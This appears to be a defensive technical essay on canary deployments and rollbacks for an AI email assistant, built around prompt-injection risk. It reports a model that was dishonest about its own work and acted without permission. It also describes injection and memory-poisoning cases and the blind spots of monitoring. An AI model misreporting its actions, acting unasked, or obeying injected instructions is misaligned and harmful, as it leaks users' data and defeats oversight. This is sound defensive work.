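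These experiments measured misbehaviour in ordinary use, not resistance to attack. The ChatGPT sample also excluded business customers and conversations with attachments, even though attachments are an obvious place to hide a prompt injection. Replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. A team interested in attacks should add every hostile email it has on file to the replay rather than wait for new ones.

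### Signals that don't depend on luck

The most informative signal comes from sending harmless test attacks through the real production path. The email team could create ordinary-looking mailboxes on both versions, containing no real data, and send each one hostile newsletters from an outside address. A successful attack would add "marigold" to a summary or forward a dummy file to a mailbox the team owns. The team needs a private list of these messages so that nobody mistakes them for a real incident, but the assistant must not see any label identifying them as tests.

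*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar end-to-end method. Google simulates attacks against products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defence, using a standard set of files and messages. Gavish reports no success rates, so the account supports the design of the test but does not show how much protection the defences add.

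Running the release gate's attacks again in production can reveal problems the gate missed, because production has its own routing, permissions and filters, any of which could differ from the test environment. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time without the output filter and 0.5% with it, and someone forgets to connect the filter in production. Of 100 test attacks, about ten would then succeed instead of the usual zero or one, and the team could discover the mistake in an hour.

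Test attacks reveal only the weaknesses they were designed to find, and the assistant may behave differently with a nearly empty test mailbox than with a real one. Test attacks can also reach people outside the test. For example, if the team puts a hostile test document into the company's shared search index, the assistant may show its contents to an uninvolved employee.

A planted secret can catch leaks caused by attacks the team didn't write. The team puts a unique fake password in a document and raises an alarm if that string appears in an outgoing message. (Such strings are also called canaries, but are unrelated to canary deployments.) The alarm won't go off if an attacker takes a different document or gets the assistant to encode or paraphrase the secret. It also misses attacks that steal nothing, such as one that hides a contract deadline from the employee.

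Filter alerts are plentiful but easy to misread. In Google's web scan, most text that matched simple injection patterns was harmless, and it was often educational material about injections. A filter on incoming mail works the same way whichever model reads the mail, so its alerts should be about as frequent in both groups unless the candidate changes the filter. Alerts on outgoing messages are more informative about the candidate. Neither kind of alert covers attacks that the filter missed, which are the most likely to succeed.

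Unusual tool calls are a more direct sign of harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists abnormal tool use and leakage alerts among the possible triggers for withdrawing a canary. It also recommends recording each tool call with its arguments, permission checks and the versions involved. But sending email is the assistant's job, so one malicious message among thousands won't noticeably change the totals. A new model may also use tools differently for good reasons. A specific rule, such as flagging any file sent to a new address just after the assistant read outside mail, would give reviewers fewer, more useful alerts.

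People can judge cases that such rules can't, but random samples contain few attacks. If reviewers read 200 of the canary's 10,000 daily requests, they have a 2% chance of seeing that day's attack. If 6% of attacks succeed, they would find a successful one about every two years. They should spend most of their time on flagged cases and read a small random sample to look for unexpected problems.

Complaints and satisfaction scores are even less reliable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in a small user test. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the full release because the model had become noticeably too eager to please. The small test lacked signals that would have shown the problem, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. No attack was involved, but a hijacked assistant could also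 get good ratings. If it summarises a message well and quietly forwards a file, the employee sees only the summary.

### Three faults that canaries missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the serving system that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. No attacker was involved.

| Fault | Models | Reported scale | First fix or rollback |
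|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first; 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
| A misconfiguration corrupted answers, for example by putting Thai characters in English text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No request count | September 2 |
| A change to token selection triggered a compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No request count | September 4 |

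The routing fault began on August 5 and affected few requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too.

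Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and deploys to small canary groups first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change.

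Anthropic doesn't say how large the canary groups were or how long they ran. The canaries may have missed the routing fault because it was at first too rare to show up in a small group, and became more common more than three weeks later because of a different change. By then, a canary for the original change would probably have ended.

A similar security fault would be very hard to detect. Suppose 0.8% of requests reached servers without an injection filter, and attacks succeeded there 10% of the time instead of 0.5%. The overall attack success rate would rise only from 0.50% to 0.58%. If the team sent 100 test attacks in separate sessions, there would be a 55% chance that at least one reached a faulty server. If it sent all 100 in one session with sticky routing, the chance would be close to 0.8%.

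Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its production systems. The email team can likewise spread test attacks across accounts and times of day and keep running them after the canary ends. A later change, including one made by the model's provider, might then trigger an alarm.

### The objection that a canary experiments on users

A canary exposes real people to a version that may be less safe, usually without asking them. The usual defence is that it exposes fewer people than a full release. In the earlier example, fully releasing the weakened candidate would cause four extra successful attacks a day, while a 1% canary would cause about one every 25 days.

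That defence depends on the canary revealing a problem. If the team watches only live traffic for 48 hours, sees nothing and then releases the candidate to everyone, the four extra attacks a day still begin, two days later. The risk to the first users is much easier to justify if the team also sends test attacks and has a stop condition that could prevent the wider release.

Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the damage to each one. Google's simple model estimates a canary's impact by multiplying the failure rate by the share of traffic, but a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. A leaked customer database could do just as much harm whether the assistant served 1% of employees or all of them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, and allows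 a canary to restrict permissions as well. The email team could start with external sending switched off, then run a second small canary with it on. If the team waited until full release to switch it on, the first live test of the assistant's most dangerous tool would involve every employee.

The team could also ask for volunteers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in testing phase for some updates. Volunteers have agreed to the risk, and they may report odd behaviour that others would ignore. They are probably more alert than the average employee, so the team should divide them at random between the two versions and not assume that others would notice the same problems.

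## What can a rollback undo?

A rollback changes which release bundle handles the next request. If a new model made the email assistant easier to hijack, the team can remove that weakness within minutes by switching back, but they can't recover a file the assistant has already sent to a stranger. The team also needs a complete earlier bundle that still works and that attackers haven't since learned to break.

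### Keeping a bundle to return to

Suppose the assistant runs on bundle 14 and the team is about to release bundle 15. Both are stored as immutable records, so any change, even to one filter threshold, creates a new bundle with a new number. Bundle 14 was the last one accepted for production, so the team keeps it running after bundle 15 takes over. Whenever a request arrives, the software reads a setting called a flag to determine which bundle handles it. To roll back, the team changes the flag from 15 to 14.

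Restoring only part of a bundle can create a version that nobody has tested. If bundle 15 changed the model, the system prompt and the filter threshold, there are eight ways to combine the old and new parts, and the team has tested only two of them. For example, the team may have cut the prompt's warning about instructions in emails because the new model ignores them without being told to. Restoring only the old model would then leave it without the warning it relied on. Restoring only the old prompt is also risky, because the new model may take an old line such as "do exactly what the message asks" more literally than the old model did.

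Claude Code users could have had a similar problem in April 2026. Anthropic added the prompt line limiting the length of answers because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, but the line also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 3% drop described earlier occurred with both Opus models, so a user who went back to Opus 4.6 to avoid it would still have had the line that caused it. Anthropic also says the line caused the drop in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line alone might have missed the problem.

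The team should rehearse the switch, because an old bundle can stop working while nobody is using it. A tool may have changed its interface, or the company may no longer have enough capacity reserved for the old model. Once a week, the team could move some test accounts back to bundle 14, give them ordinary tasks and the latest attacks, and time the process. Conversations already in progress may contain hostile text that bundle 15 read, so it is safer to end them than to continue them on bundle 14.

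### Separating urgent rules from slow models

An urgent fix and a new model need very different amounts of testing. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco handles this in its guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of customers' LLMs. The guardrails detect attacks with signatures, which match the text of known attacks and have fairly predictable effects, and with detection models, which are better at catching reworded attacks. A retrained model may start blocking messages that the old one allowed, so releasing one takes days to weeks.

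Cisco's platform runs several immutable versions of the guardrails side by side, and a central router determines which version handles each customer's requests. Normally, one version is in production and another is in a shadow run. Engineers can deploy a new version at any time because it doesn't affect customers until the router switches them to it. If the new version causes trouble, the router switches them back to the old one.

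A new signature passes through three environments. Cisco first scans every prompt in its database and compares the results with those of the old signatures. It then rescans a large set of prompts with the complete guardrails. This step is quick and takes little compute because the detection models haven't changed, so the platform can reuse their saved scores. Finally, Cisco releases the signature to customers gradually. A new detection model can spend weeks in testing without delaying the signature.

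The email team could copy most of this for its filters, but it couldn't reuse saved scores for the assistant itself, because the assistant's model can answer the same email differently each time. Swanda and colleagues report no rollback times or attack success rates, so their account is better evidence that the design is workable than that it makes customers safer.

When components are updated on separate schedules, a rollback can remove a recent fix. For example, if the team adds an urgent filter rule only to bundle 15, returning to bundle 14 removes the rule. The team should therefore add the rule to both bundles on the same day, creating bundles 15.1 and 14.1, and run a short test on each. Bundle 14.1 then replaces bundle 14 as the rollback target.

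### When to switch, and who decides

Some events, such as a confirmed leak that began with the new release, should trigger a rollback on their own. Others should trigger one only above a threshold. Suppose the team sends 100 independent test attacks a day through production and 0.5% of them normally succeed. The table compares two possible triggers.

| Trigger | False alarms at the normal 0.5% rate | Chance of an alarm in one day if the rate rises to 2% | If the rate rises to 10% |
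|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 successes | About one every ten weeks | 32% | 99.8% |
| At least 4 successes | About one every 20 months | 14% | 99.2% |

Requiring a fourth success removes most of the false alarms and hardly affects the chance of detecting a severe fault, such as a disconnected filter. But it more than halves the chance of detecting a smaller rise on any given day. A team could roll back automatically after four successes and have someone investigate after three.

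A false alarm costs the team some work and takes the new version's improvements away from employees. Let C be that cost, H the harm done if a real regression stays in place during an investigation, and p the probability that the alarm is real. Rolling back at once is the better choice on average if

p > C ÷ (C + H)

With invented values of $1,000 for C and $9,000 for H, the threshold is 10%. At that threshold, the engineer on duty should switch to the old bundle even if the alarm is probably false, and shouldn't have to wake a manager to justify it. The threshold is higher if the old bundle has known weaknesses, because returning to it then also does harm. The formula doesn't account for people starting to ignore alarms when false ones are frequent.

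Permission to roll back shouldn't include permission to deploy anything else. In May 2025, an unauthorised edit to the prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, bypassed the company's review process, according to a statement quoted by VentureBeat. An emergency switch that accepts any prompt would let a careless or malicious employee do the same. The email team's flag should accept only bundles on an approved list. The engineer on duty can then switch to bundle 14.1 without anyone else's approval, but returning to bundle 15 requires a new decision at the release gate.

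### What the switch leaves in place

A rollback can't recall sent messages or leaked data, or undo what people did because of the assistant's answers, such as paying a false invoice. After a leak, the team can change a leaked password, ask a recipient to delete a file and warn the people whose details were in it, but only changing the password reliably removes any of the danger.

Text that an attacker planted can remain after the bundle that admitted it is rolled back. Many assistants store notes about a user for later conversations, and an injected instruction in those notes will reach whichever model reads them next. In January 2026, the security company Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, an attack on OpenAI's Deep Research agent that required no click from the victim. F5, another security company, describes the attack as persistent memory poisoning. Hostile documents in the email assistant's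 search index would also remain after a rollback if the index kept updating outside the bundle.

An attack can also persist in an agent's instruction files. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak package for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that persistently alters the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises an outside AI service. Changing only the model would probably not stop the adverts. The team would also have to compare the instruction files with a clean copy and restore them.

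Software on users' own machines is harder to withdraw. In July 2025, an attacker used a stolen access token to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and version 1.84.0 was released with that code. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped it from working. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, replaced the compromised credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Version 1.84.0 was no longer distributed, but users who had installed it still had it. RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the vulnerability record, recommends upgrading and removing every installation of 1.84.0.

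A full rollback is impossible once the provider has retired the old model. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that OpenAI announced the end of this popular ChatGPT model in November while its replacement, GPT-6.2, was still rolling out. Some users considered the replacement worse. A deployer needs to check its old model's retirement date before releasing a new one.

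Other faults are in the provider's servers, which a deployer cannot roll back. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice about one such fault. An update to Anthropic's serving software made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, until Anthropic rolled the update back. A customer who had pinned Opus 4.1 could only wait or move to another model. Anthropic then found that the older Opus 4 had a problem too, so a rollback that fixes one model may leave others affected.

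Finally, the old bundle's test results go out of date. Bundle 14 may have passed the gate in March against the attacks known then, but attackers have had months to find new ones. The team can't assume that bundle 14 is safer than bundle 15 just because it came first, and should test both whenever new attacks are discovered.

### Rollback and its alternatives

A team with a live problem can combine several responses, and the fastest is often not the one that solves the problem.

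| Response | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The latest release caused the problem, and the old bundle resists the attack | It withdraws every improvement in the release, including security fixes |
| Forward fix, meaning a corrected new version | The old versions share the weakness or no longer run | Users stay exposed while the team writes and tests it |
| Filter rule | The attack has recognisable wording or structure | Attackers can reword it, and the rule may stop legitimate mail |
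| Removed permission | The harm depends on one action, such as sending mail outside the company | Employees lose that action |
| Shutdown | The harm is serious and nobody knows the cause, or no safe version exists | Employees lose the whole assistant |

Amazon responded to another problem by releasing a new version with tighter permissions. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt-injection weaknesses in two coding tools. If a user had the agent open a malicious file, the agent could run certain commands without asking. According to OffSeq, a security site that republished the bulletin, users had to install the new version, which requires confirmation for those actions. Rolling back would not have helped if earlier versions also ran the commands without asking.

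A team can restrict the assistant for only the people most at risk. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes an option intended for the small set of ChatGPT users who might need stronger security. The email team could similarly keep external sending off for the finance department and leave it on for everyone else. This makes sense when every version has the weakness and a full fix is months away.

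Rollback is usually the best first response to a regression the team has traced to one release, because the old bundle has passed the gate and run in production. Removing a permission is better when the cause is unclear but the dangerous action is obvious. It protects users from weaknesses in both the old and new versions and gives the team time to find out which version is safer.

### One incident with the email assistant

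In this hypothetical case, the team releases bundle 15 on Monday with a new model and a shorter prompt. On Tuesday, the company starts receiving 200 hostile emails a day as part of a mass attack, and 10% of them succeed. The team writes a filter rule that cuts the success rate to 1% and adds it to bundles 14 and 15, making 14.1 and 15.1.

At 10:00 on Thursday, an alarm goes off because the planted fake password has appeared in a message to an outside address. The message came from an employee's real mailbox, so it isn't one of the team's own tests. At 10:04, the engineer on duty switches off external sending for everyone, which stops further leaks by email whichever bundle caused them. At 10:10, they move all traffic to bundle 14.1 and end the open conversations. If the team had kept only the original bundle 14, the rollback would have removed Tuesday's rule and let the mass attack succeed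 18 more times a day.

The team finds the email that caused the leak and replays it 50 times against each bundle in a test account. It hijacks bundle 15.1 nine times and bundle 14.1 never. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.003), but the true rate for 14.1 could still be almost 6%. Another 250 attempts without a success lower the upper limit on that rate to about 1%. These tests cover only that email, so the team also runs the other attacks in its suite before it switches external sending back on.

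The logs show that the email reached 60 mailboxes. Bundle 15.1 had processed it in 40 of them, and the attack succeeded seven times. In five cases, the assistant sent documents to the attacker, including the one containing the fake password. In the other two, it saved a note to copy future reports to the attacker's address. The rollback probably prevented three or four more hijackings from the remaining 20 copies.

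It did nothing about the first seven. The team has to change the real passwords that the leaked documents exposed and tell the people affected. It also has to delete the two notes before restoring external sending, since bundle 14.1 would read them as ordinary preferences. Restoring every employee's notes from Sunday's backup would be more thorough, but it would erase four days of legitimate notes. The team decides to delete all notes written in conversations that included the hostile email and to search the rest for the attacker's address.

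### Reversals on record

The best-documented reversals mostly concern bad behaviour or poor quality, not attacks. The table lists six changes and how the companies responded.

| Change | Went live | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | April 24–25, 2025 | Prompt patch on April 27; full rollback began on April 28 |
| xAI's unauthorised Grok prompt edit | May 14, 2025 | Previous prompt restored by May 16 |
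| xAI's code update that added old instructions to Grok's prompt | July 7, 2025 | Replies paused after 16 hours; code later removed |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | Reverted on April 7 |
| Claude Code's caching fault | March 26, 2026 | Fixed in a new version on April 10 |
| Claude Code's limit on answer length | April 16, 2026 | Reverted on April 20 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's tendency to flatter users and validate their doubts or anger. No evaluation in the release process measured this tendency.

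OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started the full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The prompt change created a new combination of model and prompt, but this was a reasonable risk for a day because the alternative was to leave the model as it was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and the company couldn't withdraw the advice that some of them had already received.

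OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It had not announced the April update because it expected subtle effects, and it promised to announce such changes in future.

**xAI.** Users found the first of Grok's 2025 prompt problems by reading the prompt, which in February contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin said the company reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer afterwards. The Decoder suspects xAI was using other controls. Changes in the posts and articles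 Grok read could also explain the softer answers, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the prompt alone.

In May, the unauthorised edit made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. After restoring the old prompt, xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Those measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update had added outdated instructions to the prompt. xAI removed lines one by one to find the harmful ones, which included an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI paused Grok's replies before it had a fix, which was better than guessing which earlier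 version was safe.

Even a careful rollback could have missed the cause. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts, so restoring an earlier published prompt would not necessarily have removed it. A change to the public prompt may also have contributed. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had used that prompt to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Reversing either change alone might have fixed only part of the problem.

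**Claude Code.** The three changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent, and Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the first change. It first tried making the effort setting more visible so that users would raise it themselves, but most kept the lower default. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent analysis by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research first.

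After fixing the faults, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. It believes the caching fault also explains separate reports of those limits running out too quickly. Anthropic promised to test every prompt change to Claude Code on each model. It also added guidance to CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for its coding agent, so that model-specific changes apply only to the intended model. For changes that might reduce quality, it plans gradual releases and longer observation periods.

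The July Grok incident came closest to a security regression, since xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist content in users' posts. But nobody published attack success rates from before and after the update. The Amazon Q case was a security failure, but the danger came from code an attacker had inserted, not from a release that was easier to attack.

OpenAI stopped another release before it needed a rollback. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These regressions were in the model's own conduct, but a model that acts without asking might also give an attacker more opportunities.

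There is no known, well-documented case of a company rolling back a release because it measured a rise in attack success. Companies may have done this quietly, especially during canaries that affected few people. In the OpenAI, Grok and Claude Code cases, users could see that the answers had got worse, and many complained. If hijackings of an email assistant rose from 0.5% to 1% of attempts, most victims would notice nothing, so the team would have to detect the rise itself before it could consider a rollback.
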